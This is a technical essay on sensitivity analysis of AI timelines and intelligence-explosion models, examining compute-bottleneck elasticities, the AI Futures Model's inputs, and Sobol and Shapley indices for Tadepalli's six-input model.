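The last row uses general wage levels near each company to isolate changes in pay that don't come from AI research. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the second column. In the first column, calculating compute prices differently moves σ below 1, though not to a value statistically distinguishable from 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards isn't statistically distinguishable from 1 either. No published run combines these two changes, so the support for good substitutes is weaker than the headline estimate suggests.

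The second column is steadier, but research compute is always one third of training compute in the data, so nearly the same series appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of σ therefore depends on how headcount moved with prices after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they are in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

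They don't settle on either equation. The first, which uses raw compute, relies on better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. This is evidence against the raw-compute equation, but it doesn't establish the other, since both could be wrong.

### Reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) appeared a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper and answers an earlier version of the objection, which borrowed elasticities from manufacturing and other industries. It asks how fast software progress could become with unlimited cognitive labour and today's compute. If compute has weight α in research, the ceiling relative to the present pace is

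α^(1/ρ),

where ρ is the substitutability parameter used in GATE and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Forethought gives compute a weight of one half. The last column repeats the calculation with the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill use.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, compute weight ½ | Ceiling, compute weight ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 1.5× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

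A value of σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but may still allow a very large speed-up. Whitfill and Wu's value of 0.89, for example, would put the ceiling at about 325 times the present pace if compute has a weight of one half. In their second equation, even the top of the interval, 0.7, allows only about a sixfold speed-up.

Economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought argues that ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because ceilings below about 30 seem too low. With unlimited skilled labour, a company could choose and design experiments better, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of its software. Forethought's view of the ceiling is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling instead.

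Other arguments concern the elasticity estimates. In studies of other industries, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, when producers have had time to reorganise around the input that has become abundant. Forethought suggests that fast automated researchers could do this in days or weeks.

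The most important reply is that if an algorithm needs half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the frontier count. Forethought responds that the number of these experiments has fallen sharply over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. If that is right, it contradicts the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data and makes an elasticity near zero hard to believe. But the response depends on separating algorithmic progress from the growth in compute that accompanied it, and Chan and colleagues doubt that this can be done.

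Forethought also runs a one-at-a-time sweep, setting ρ to −0.2, −0.1 and −0.01 while keeping the weight of compute at one half. It concludes that the value of ρ makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But under the formula, ρ matters sooner. With a thousand times more labour, research runs at about 10 times the present pace if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times if ρ = 0. With 100,000 times more, the figures are 20 and 316.

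The sweep also omits the weight of compute, which Forethought treats as less important. At ρ = −0.2, raising the weight from one half to two thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. Lowering ρ to −0.34 instead, well outside the range of the sweep, would cut the ceiling by about the same amount.

Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. The range reflects uncertainty about bottlenecks but doesn't separate the effects of ρ, the weight of compute and the returns to research. These inputs are also linked to the initial speed-up. For example, at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, software progress can never exceed six times its present pace, so an initial speed-up of eight is impossible. A simulation that drew the initial speed-up independently of these inputs would include inconsistent combinations.

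### Treating the equation as an uncertain input

The disagreement about cheaper experiments is about an equation, not the value of a parameter. With hardware fixed, there are three possibilities:

| What limits research besides labour | Effect of doubling software efficiency | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Twice the labour, same compute | r > 1 if σ > 1; β < 0 if σ < 1 |
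| Experiments near the frontier | Twice the labour, same number of experiments | r > 1 if σ > 1; β < 0 if σ < 1 |
| Experiments at a fixed level of capability | Twice the labour and twice the experiments | r > 1 for every σ |

In the second row, better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier models more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments doesn't change. In the third row, doubling both inputs doubles research output whatever the elasticity. (This condition follows from Whitfill and Wu's production function, but their paper doesn't include the case.)

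An analyst who uses the third equation could sweep σ from 0.1 to 3, or calculate its Sobol indices, and correctly find that σ never determines whether progress accelerates. The same analysis with the first equation could rank σ as the most influential parameter. Neither analysis would show that its finding depends on the choice of equation, however large the sample.

One remedy is to add the switch between equations described earlier, with a probability for each setting. Suppose the output is 1 if a software intelligence explosion occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Under the favourable equation it occurs whenever r exceeds 1, and under the other, with σ below 1, it never occurs. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, the results are as follows (again an illustrative calculation):

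| Probability of the favourable equation | Probability of an explosion | First-order index of r | First-order index of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 1.00 | not included |
| 80% | 47% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.29 | 0.41 |

If the analysis includes only the favourable equation, r appears to account for all the uncertainty. If the two equations are equally likely, the probability of an explosion is half as large, and learning which equation is right would remove more of the variance than learning the exact value of r. The remaining variance comes from the interaction between r and the choice of equation, since r matters only under the favourable one.

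The ranking changes with the odds assigned to each equation, and no one has a reliable way to set those odds. An author should therefore publish separate results for each equation as well as the combined indices, so that readers who disagree about the odds can apply their own.

Experiments could reduce the uncertainty about compute bottlenecks. Among other tests, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. Researchers can't use company records to isolate the effect of compute, because compute budgets, team sizes and model sizes have all grown together.

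## The AI Futures Model: many inputs, some of them correlated

Correlations make company records hard to interpret, and they also cause problems among a model's inputs. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) presents a model of when AI will automate AI research and how fast capabilities will rise afterwards. The model has 33 inputs, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa. The developers, a forecasting group, deliberately correlated some of these inputs. METR measures what AI systems can do, and its data anchor the AI Futures Model's forecasts.

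### From coding to superintelligence

The model has three stages, each ending at a milestone:

1. **Automating coding.** An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. To estimate how much effective compute it needs, the developers extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in the time people take, that AI can complete with a given reliability.
2. **Automating research taste.** Taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers obsolete.
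3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. At that point, its lead over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experimentation, which depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Labour and compute are slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15, or an elasticity of substitution of 0.87. Additional coding labour therefore helps less and less once AI has automated coding, and the speed of takeoff then depends mainly on taste and compute.

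The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating, with no extra coding or compute. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let β measure how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of research speed then takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is the formula from the simplified Forethought model, with r = m/β. The median inputs are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If m were 27% higher, b would be 1 and the slowdown would disappear. (The 27% is calculated from the published medians.)

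In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1 and taste alone produces acceleration. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence because the model also includes growth in compute.

### Forecasts from the simulation

Two of the developers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, run the Monte Carlo simulation with their own input values. Lifland's median date for the automated coder is late 2030. His runs give a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of that milestone and a 43% chance within three years.

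Lifland then adjusts these results using his own judgement. He moves the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He raises the chance of a takeoff within a year to 30% and within three years to 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. No analysis of the model's inputs could account for the 17-point increase in the three-year figure, because it comes from his judgement rather than the model.

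Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for dates. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about parameter values. If he is right, a sensitivity analysis would be most useful for comparing different equations, as with the switch between compute bottlenecks.

### The inputs with the largest effects

The developers used what they call a "basic" sensitivity analysis to choose the five main sliders on the model's website, which control the inputs with the largest effects on dates and takeoff. The date of the automated coder depends heavily on the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon that an automated coder needs, and whether each doubling gets easier. The time from automated coder to superintelligence is instead most sensitive to how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs can also lengthen this period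 beyond 6.5 years, including the rate of software progress in 2024 and the slowdown from having a tenth as much compute for experiments.

METR pays particular attention to one input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", g, which is the length of each doubling of the time horizon relative to the one before. Growth is exponential if g is 1 and superexponential if g is below 1, meaning that each doubling is faster than the last. Changing g alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

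The late date corresponds to g = 1. Kokotajlo also sets g to 1 but keeps his own values for the other inputs, and he gets 2034. The same value of g therefore gives dates 15 years apart, depending on the baseline. A one-at-a-time sweep from either baseline would correctly show that g is important, but its estimate of the delay would be of little use to someone who preferred the other baseline.

### Kokotajlo's two changes

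Kokotajlo's exponential run delays the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortens the doubling time to about four months, in line with recent progress, the date becomes 2030.

The two effects cannot be additive in years. In the exponential case, the shorter doubling time brings the automated coder forward by four years. If it did the same in the superexponential case, the model would put the automated coder's arrival in 2025, before Kokotajlo published the forecast.

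A simplified calculation shows which inputs interact. If the current doubling takes time T and the horizon must double n more times, the total is

T × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g),

or nT when g = 1. The table gives illustrative results in years. It treats doublings as a function of calendar time and leaves out AI's effect on research, whereas the full model links the horizon to effective compute.

| Trend | T = 6 months, n = 20 | T = 4 months, n = 20 | T = 6 months, n = 10 |
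|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, g = 0.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Exponential, g = 1 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Shortening the doubling time cuts both totals by a third, so the effects of T and g add on a log scale. Requiring fewer doublings cuts the exponential total by half but the superexponential total by only a quarter. The required horizon matters much more when growth is exponential, and this interaction remains on a log scale.

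The spread between 10 and 20 doublings is realistic. Kokotajlo wonders whether an automated coder needs a time horizon of one month or a hundred years, which differ by about ten doublings.

He also doubts that the required horizon should stay fixed when the trend changes. On the natural interpretation, a horizon of one month means that an AI is the better choice for tasks much shorter than a month and a human for tasks much longer. Under exponential growth the horizon is always finite, so no AI is ever better at tasks of every length. Anyone who expects such an AI and also insists on exponential growth must therefore interpret the horizon differently, which changes the requirement for the automated coder. A sweep that changes g alone combines a growth trend from one interpretation with a requirement from the other.

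### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

The group published its earlier models in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The earlier timelines models forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone with a stricter efficiency requirement than the automated coder. A simple version extrapolated the growth of the time horizon to the level required for this milestone and adjusted for AI speeding up research.

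The computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the result of the superexponential version barely changes with the starting horizon. The first doubling took T = 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With g = 0.9, the total time given by the formula above can never exceed T / (1 − g), or 45 months, however many doublings are needed.

As an illustration using the model's published settings, suppose AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and must reach a horizon of ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year. Without any speed-up from AI research, this takes 3.1 years on the superexponential trend and 6.1 on the exponential one. If the starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds instead, the superexponential forecast rises only to 3.7 years, while the exponential forecast rises to 19.5. A sweep would therefore rank the starting horizon near the bottom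 on the superexponential trend and near the top on the exponential one.

A Reddit user made this change in the actual simulation. The most likely arrival date remained in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Each forecaster gave the superexponential trend a probability of roughly 40%, and those runs are concentrated in the early part of the forecast. The criticism therefore applies strongly to that part and less to the median.

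titotal also pointed out that the 10% reduction was the same in every superexponential run. Sobol indices for that simulation would therefore have missed one of its most influential assumptions.

In a more elaborate version of the model, the problem was instead the range of values tested for one input. This version included a forecast of when AI would match the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and the developers estimated the best human score at 1.5. They assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, and found that the choice made little difference. But every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, so the test left out values that would change the conclusion, such as 1.4, at which AI would never reach the target.

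Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. A later version varied the 10% reduction between runs. They also agreed to explain that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement, so the fitted curve did not feed directly into the simulation. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. At first they didn't expect the criticisms to change their median much, though Lifland later thought the resulting changes might.

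They defend the superexponential trend by arguing that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. This supports including such a trend, but it doesn't establish when the horizon becomes infinite. In the simple formula, that date depends only on T and g, which are both uncertain because they are estimated from a few years of noisy data.

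### A simpler model with eight inputs

Kwa's alternative does not use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. It also rules out superexponential growth in the horizon and complete automation of research. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032.

METR tests each input by fixing it at a series of values while drawing the other inputs from their distributions, and plots the median date for each value. The plots show the direction of each effect and any thresholds, without depending on a baseline. The two inputs that delay automation most are β, the rate at which software progress gets harder, and 1/v, the slowness of automation. If 1/v is 2, effective compute must grow by a factor of e² (about seven) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

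A plot for one input averages over the others, so it can hide interactions. In this model, the two influential inputs largely multiply. Raising the automated share from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% takes approximately

5.1 × (1/v) / (annual growth of effective compute in natural logarithms)

years. Kwa's initial growth rates of 5-fold for software and 2.6-fold for computing power make the divisor 2.6. Moving 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2, the ends of his range, then lengthens the wait from 3.0 to 8.4 years. If a high β halves the divisor, the same move lengthens it from 6.0 to 16.7 years, so slow automation costs twice as many years. (The calculation holds growth constant, unlike the full model.)

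Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and a high β. His results don't quite support this. The median date passes 2036 when 1/v exceeds 3.6, and his range for 1/v extends to 4.2, so slow automation alone is enough at the top of the range. Plotting the median for pairs of 1/v and β values would show how much a high β lowers the 3.6 threshold.

Kwa also infers that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. His simpler model gives a similar median, but treating labour and compute as Cobb-Douglas inputs makes the date earlier, while leaving out superexponential growth and full automation makes it later. These effects could cancel at the median and still give very different chances of an early or late date. Lifland thinks the simpler model gives an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agrees that he is more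 uncertain overall than his model implies.

### Correlated inputs and Sobol indices

The AI Futures Project correlates the inputs that govern how quickly AI improves at coding with those that govern how quickly it improves at research taste. This is plausible, since the same advances in training could improve both. But the usual split of variance into separate effects and interactions requires independent inputs.

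Two invented examples show what goes wrong. Let q be the pace of improvement in coding and w the pace of improvement in taste. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The output is q + w in the first example and w alone in the second.

| Output | Input | First-order index | Total-order index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q + w | q | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
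| q + w | w | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| w | q | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| w | w | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The first output is a sum with no interaction, yet its first-order indices add up to 1.5. Learning q removes three quarters of the variance, partly because q also gives information about w. Once w is known, only a quarter of the variance remains for q to explain, so the total-order indices are smaller than the first-order ones, which is impossible with independent inputs.

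Each index still answers the question in its definition, but the gap between the two no longer measures interactions.

Pick-freeze as described also doesn't work here, because replacing one input's values with independent draws would pair fast progress in coding with slow progress in taste far more often than the correlation implies. The resulting indices would be those of a model with independent inputs.

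One remedy is to use Shapley effects, which apply a rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among a group. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another and calculates how much each one reduces the variance. An input's Shapley effect is its average reduction over every possible order.

For q + w, learning q before w removes 0.75 of the variance, and learning it after w removes 0.25, so q's Shapley effect is the average, 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. They also divide interactions among the inputs involved. In the earlier example y = (r − 1) · a, where r and a are independent, the Shapley effects are 0.875 for r and 0.125 for a.

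The last two rows of the table show a drawback of Shapley effects. The output depends only on w, but q still gets an eighth of the credit because it is correlated with w. This could easily happen in the AI Futures Model. If the output is the time from automated coder to superintelligence, inputs for progress in coding may have little effect of their own but still be correlated with progress in taste. A Shapley effect combines an input's own effect with the credit it gets through correlation, so an analyst should also report a total-order index before deciding whether an input affects takeoff directly.

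Exact Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. A model with 33 inputs has about 8.6 billion subsets of inputs, so analysts estimate the effects from a random sample of input orderings. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to put all the correlated inputs into one group and calculate ordinary Sobol indices for the group. This works if the group is independent of the other inputs, but it doesn't show how much each input within the group contributes.

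Sometimes the modeller can avoid correlated inputs by choosing different ones. Kwa's model needs one exponent for labour and one for compute, and the two are not independent. He draws their sum and labour's share of it independently, then calculates the exponents from them. An analyst can then use the standard method to calculate Sobol indices for the sum and the share.

### Early dates and fast takeoffs

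Monte Carlo filtering is another way to use runs with correlated inputs. The analyst selects the runs that meet some condition and checks whether their inputs differ from those of the other runs. The method needs no new runs, and the inputs can remain correlated.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* takeoff model estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened each period to account for AI speeding up research. With its median inputs, b was about 0.7, meaning each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last. In the newer AI Futures Model, b is at least that low in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

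These two percentages also show how much likelier an early superhuman coder is when b is low:

(0.35 / 0.17) / (0.65 / 0.83) ≈ 2.6.

A run with b below 0.7 is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as a run with a higher b. (This ratio is calculated from the published shares.)

The association does not show that a low b causes an early date. The developers say it arises because some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder, and that the correlation between coding and taste adds to it. Rerunning the simulation without that correlation would separate the two explanations. If the 35% then fell most of the way to 17%, the association would come mainly from an assumption about the inputs and not from the model's equations.

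Kokotajlo isn't sure that early dates go with fast takeoffs. If AI takes longer to automate research, more computing power will have accumulated by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast. Someone who accepts this argument should not treat an early superhuman coder as evidence for a fast takeoff just because the two are correlated in the simulation.

The result of filtering also depends on the condition used to select runs. In the example y = (r − 1) · a, selecting the runs with y above 0 gives runs with r above 1 and the full range of a, so a appears irrelevant. Selecting the runs with y above 0.25 keeps only 8% of them, all with a above 0.5. In this model, the strength of feedback, a, doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but strong acceleration requires a high value of a. An analyst interested in extreme takeoffs should therefore filter for them specifically.

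### Dividing up a five-year delay

With median inputs, the simple *AI 2027* timelines model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less effect from AI research automation before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
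| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Adding compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The announcement doesn't state the order in which the developers made these changes or whether they tested each one separately. If the changes interact, the order can alter each change's share of the difference. For example, suppose only two changes explain the forecast's whole rise from 2 years to 7, measured from the start of 2025. Change A doubles the time remaining, and change B multiplies it by 1.75.

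| Method | Delay from A | Delay from B |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | 2 years | 3 years |
| B before A | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Average of both orders | 2.75 years | 2.25 years |

Both orders give a total of five years, but which change matters more depends on the order. The average is the Shapley rule again, applied to years of delay instead of shares of variance. Four changes can be made in 24 possible orders, but these use only 16 different combinations of old and new settings. Since the comparison uses one median run per model, 16 runs would be enough to calculate the average exactly and show how much each share depends on the order.

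The inputs probably interact. For instance, slower growth in compute should cause a longer delay if research needs compute for experiments. The published shares are still a reasonable guide to which changes deserve attention, but whether a change accounts for one year or two may depend on the order in which the changes are applied.

The size of the delay also depends on which version of the old model is used as the baseline. The five-year figure compares the new model with the superexponential version. The exponential version predicted September 2028, so using it as the baseline makes the delay only 3.25 years. The developers prefer the larger figure because the new model's median inputs also give superexponential growth.

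An ordinary sensitivity analysis of the old model would not have revealed the delay due to research automation, because it would have varied the inputs and left the model's equations and code unchanged. Part of the delay comes from an equation that left out diminishing returns to software research, an assumption the developers hadn't realised they were making. Another part comes from how the old model estimated AI's contribution to research before the superhuman coder, where a bug accounted for about half of the difference from the new model.

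## Tadepalli's model: Sobol indices for a software intelligence explosion

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, presents a model with six inputs and one yes-or-no output, whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. He draws the inputs independently, so the standard calculation of Sobol indices works. It doesn't work for the AI Futures Model, because that model's inputs are correlated.

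### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν (nu), is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the stock of computing power stay fixed. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so the tasks left to people limit overall research progress.

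If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, as in Davidson's simplified formula and in GATE. Written with σ in place of ρ, the ceiling on research output is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the researchers would produce without AI.

If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Its research output can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, whatever share of the tasks AI can do. Efficiency gains raise that limit by adding automated researchers, as population growth adds human ones.

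An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

### Two conditions and six inputs

Tadepalli states each condition as a return to research that must exceed 1, like r in the growth-based models. The level of AI technology, A, has no natural unit, so he replaces it with growth rates that someone could measure. When technology grows at a steady rate g_A while research input grows at g_R, the idea-production equation gives

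β g_A = λ g_R.

Efficiency grows η (eta) times as fast as technology, which means g_ν = η g_A. The efficiency returns are λη/β, and substituting the steady-growth relation turns this into

r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1.

For capability, the quantity that has to grow is the ceiling. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, grows at a rate g_h. Only a share s of this growth comes from software, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips rules out. A further input, k, describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. At 0.52, it automates 30%. The human share of tasks shrinks at the rate k·s·g_h, the ceiling rises 1/(1−σ) times as fast, and the second condition is

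r_C = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1.

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of efficiency on a fixed task | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| g_R | Growth of research input | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| g_h | Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| s | Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
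| k | How quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

The growth rates are continuous annual rates, so 0.92 means efficiency rises by a factor of e^0.92, or 2.5, each year. The range for each of the two log-normal inputs covers 95% of its probability.

At the baseline, r_E is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Software-driven horizon growth of 0.88 a year shrinks the human share of tasks at 1.16 a year and raises the ceiling at 2.97 a year, so r_C is 2.97 / 0.86 = 3.45. Capability is far above its threshold, while efficiency is only just above its own.

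### Sobol indices for a yes-or-no output

Tadepalli ran the model on 200,000 random draws of the six inputs. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

To calculate Sobol indices, Tadepalli sets the output to 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The output's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws with an explosion. That gives 0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25, about the maximum for a yes-or-no output.

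Efficiency progress (g_ν) has a first-order index of 0.45, so learning it exactly would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.14 on average, which is the variance of an event with a probability of 16% or 84%. Research-input growth has an index of 0.11, k and σ have 0.02 each, s has 0.01, and horizon growth rounds to 0.00. Learning all five of these other inputs would remove 24% of the variance.

Tadepalli also shows that faster efficiency progress makes an explosion more likely. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Both figures follow from his input ranges. If g_ν is below 0.64, it is lower than every allowed value of g_R, so there is no explosion whatever the other inputs are. If g_ν is above 1.15, it exceeds every allowed value of g_R, so an explosion depends only on the capability condition,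 which holds 85% of the time.

Engineers who study structural failure use the same kind of output. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) warns that pick-freeze estimates for it often converge too slowly to be practical. The problem is worst when the event is rare, because both runs in most pairs then have the same result. An event that occurs in half of 200,000 draws doesn't have this problem.

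A yes-or-no output also discards the strength of the acceleration. In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r* − 1), where r* is the lower of the two returns. The growth rate rises by only 5% per doubling at the baseline r* of 1.07, but by a factor of 2.3 at 2.21, the top of the 95% interval. Both count as explosions, so an input could strongly affect how much growth accelerates without affecting the published indices.

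### How much of the variance comes from interactions

The six first-order indices add up to 0.61, so interactions account for about 39% of the variance. The joint index for the five inputs other than g_ν shows how much of that 39% involves g_ν. The shares below are calculated from the published indices, which Tadepalli rounds to two decimals.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| g_ν alone | 0.45 |
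| The other five inputs, each alone | 0.16 |
| Interactions among the other five | 0.08 |
| Interactions between g_ν and the others | 0.31 |

Learning the other five inputs would remove 24% of the variance on average and leave 76%, so the total-order index of efficiency progress (g_ν) is 0.76. Learning only g_ν would remove 45% on average and leave 55%. The other five inputs are therefore involved in 55% of the variance, more than twice the 24% that learning them would remove.

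The claim that efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined is correct for first-order effects, where its Sobol index is 0.45 and the others sum to 0.24. The other inputs can still matter once efficiency progress is known. Slow g_ν is enough to settle whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, but if g_ν is fast, the capability condition may still not be met.

### A sweep by hand

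The model is simple enough for a one-at-a-time sweep with a pocket calculator. Starting from r_E = 1.07 and r_C = 3.45, each input moves to the low and high ends of its range while the others stay at the baseline:

| Input | At the low end | At the high end | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | r_E = 0.49 | r_E = 2.35 | yes, below 0.86 |
| g_R | r_E = 1.44, r_C = 4.64 | r_E = 0.80, r_C = 2.58 | yes, above 0.92 |
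| g_h | r_C = 2.81 | r_C = 4.22 | no |
| s | r_C = 2.34 | r_C = 5.35 | no |
| k | r_C = 1.37 | r_C = 4.92 | no |
| σ | r_C = 1.35 | r_C = 7.91 | no |

(Tadepalli does not publish this sweep. The values follow from his formulas and ranges.)

Only g_ν and g_R change the outcome. An analyst who relied only on this result would conclude that the explosion depends on efficiency alone and might fix k, σ, s and g_h at their baseline values.

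Changing two inputs together contradicts this. With k at 0.52 and σ at 0, r_C is 3.45 × (0.52 / 1.31) × 0.39 = 0.53, and the capability condition fails by a wide margin. The condition also fails when a low s is combined with a low k (r_C = 0.93) or a low σ (r_C = 0.91). These three runs would be enough to disprove a claim that capability is sufficient everywhere in the published ranges. When all five inputs to r_C take their least favourable values, r_C falls to 0.22.

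Such combinations make the capability condition fail in about 15% of the Monte Carlo draws, although no single change from the baseline can make it fail.

The baseline contributes to the problem because its values of k and σ lie well above the middle of their distributions, which is why the simulation's median r_C is 2.01 and not 3.45. But a more central starting point would not have fixed the sweep. With every input at its median, r_C is 1.93, and lowering k to 0.52 still leaves it at 1.02. The condition is a product of several factors, and changing any one of them alone leaves the result just inside the safe region.

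### Small first-order indices hide the same effects

Both the sweep and the first-order indices show that k and σ have little effect individually, but neither measures the interaction between these two parameters. Tadepalli doesn't publish total-order indices, which include that interaction, but numerically integrating over his distributions gives approximate values. The same calculation reproduces his 49% and his index of 0.45.

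| Input | First-order index, published | Total-order index, calculated | Explosion share at the low and high ends of the range, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0% and 85% |
| g_R | 0.11 | 0.38 | 78% and 21% |
| k | 0.02 | 0.16 | 31% and 56% |
| σ | 0.02 | 0.16 | 34% and 56% |
| s | 0.01 | 0.11 | 38% and 55% |
| g_h | 0.00 | 0.05 | 45% and 53% |

The total-order indices of k and σ are about eight times their first-order indices and are too large to justify holding either input constant.

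A first-order index for a yes-or-no output can be small even when the input has a large effect. The last column of the table shows that moving k from one end of its range to the other raises the share of explosions from 31% to 56%. Most readers would call that an important difference, but it corresponds to an index of only 0.02. The index squares the deviations from the average, so a shift of 12 or 13 percentage points either way contributes little compared with the total variance of 0.25. Authors who want to show how much an input changes the chance of an explosion should report the shares as well as the index.

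### The range for horizon growth

Horizon growth has the lowest index, and its range is also the narrowest relative to its baseline. Tadepalli uses the doubling time since 2023, which METR (2026) estimates at 131 days, and takes the range from the statistical confidence interval. This interval doesn't include uncertainty about which period to use. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 196 days, which implies a growth rate of 1.29 a year. Its estimate since 2024 is 89 days, which implies 2.84. Both growth rates are outside Tadepalli's range of 1.57 to 2.36.

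The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the earlier version of its task suite, METR had estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, or growth of 1.53 a year. Replacing the suite alone moved the estimate from just outside the range to its centre. METR also had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it expects to take people at least eight hours, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

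The range for g_h was too narrow, but widening it makes little difference to the ranking, and the conclusion that learning g_h alone would resolve little uncertainty still holds. If g_h is log-uniform between 1.29 and 2.84, its first-order index rises only to about 0.01 and its total-order index to about 0.10. The share of explosions is about 39% at the slow end and 55% at the fast end. These figures are also calculated from his other distributions.

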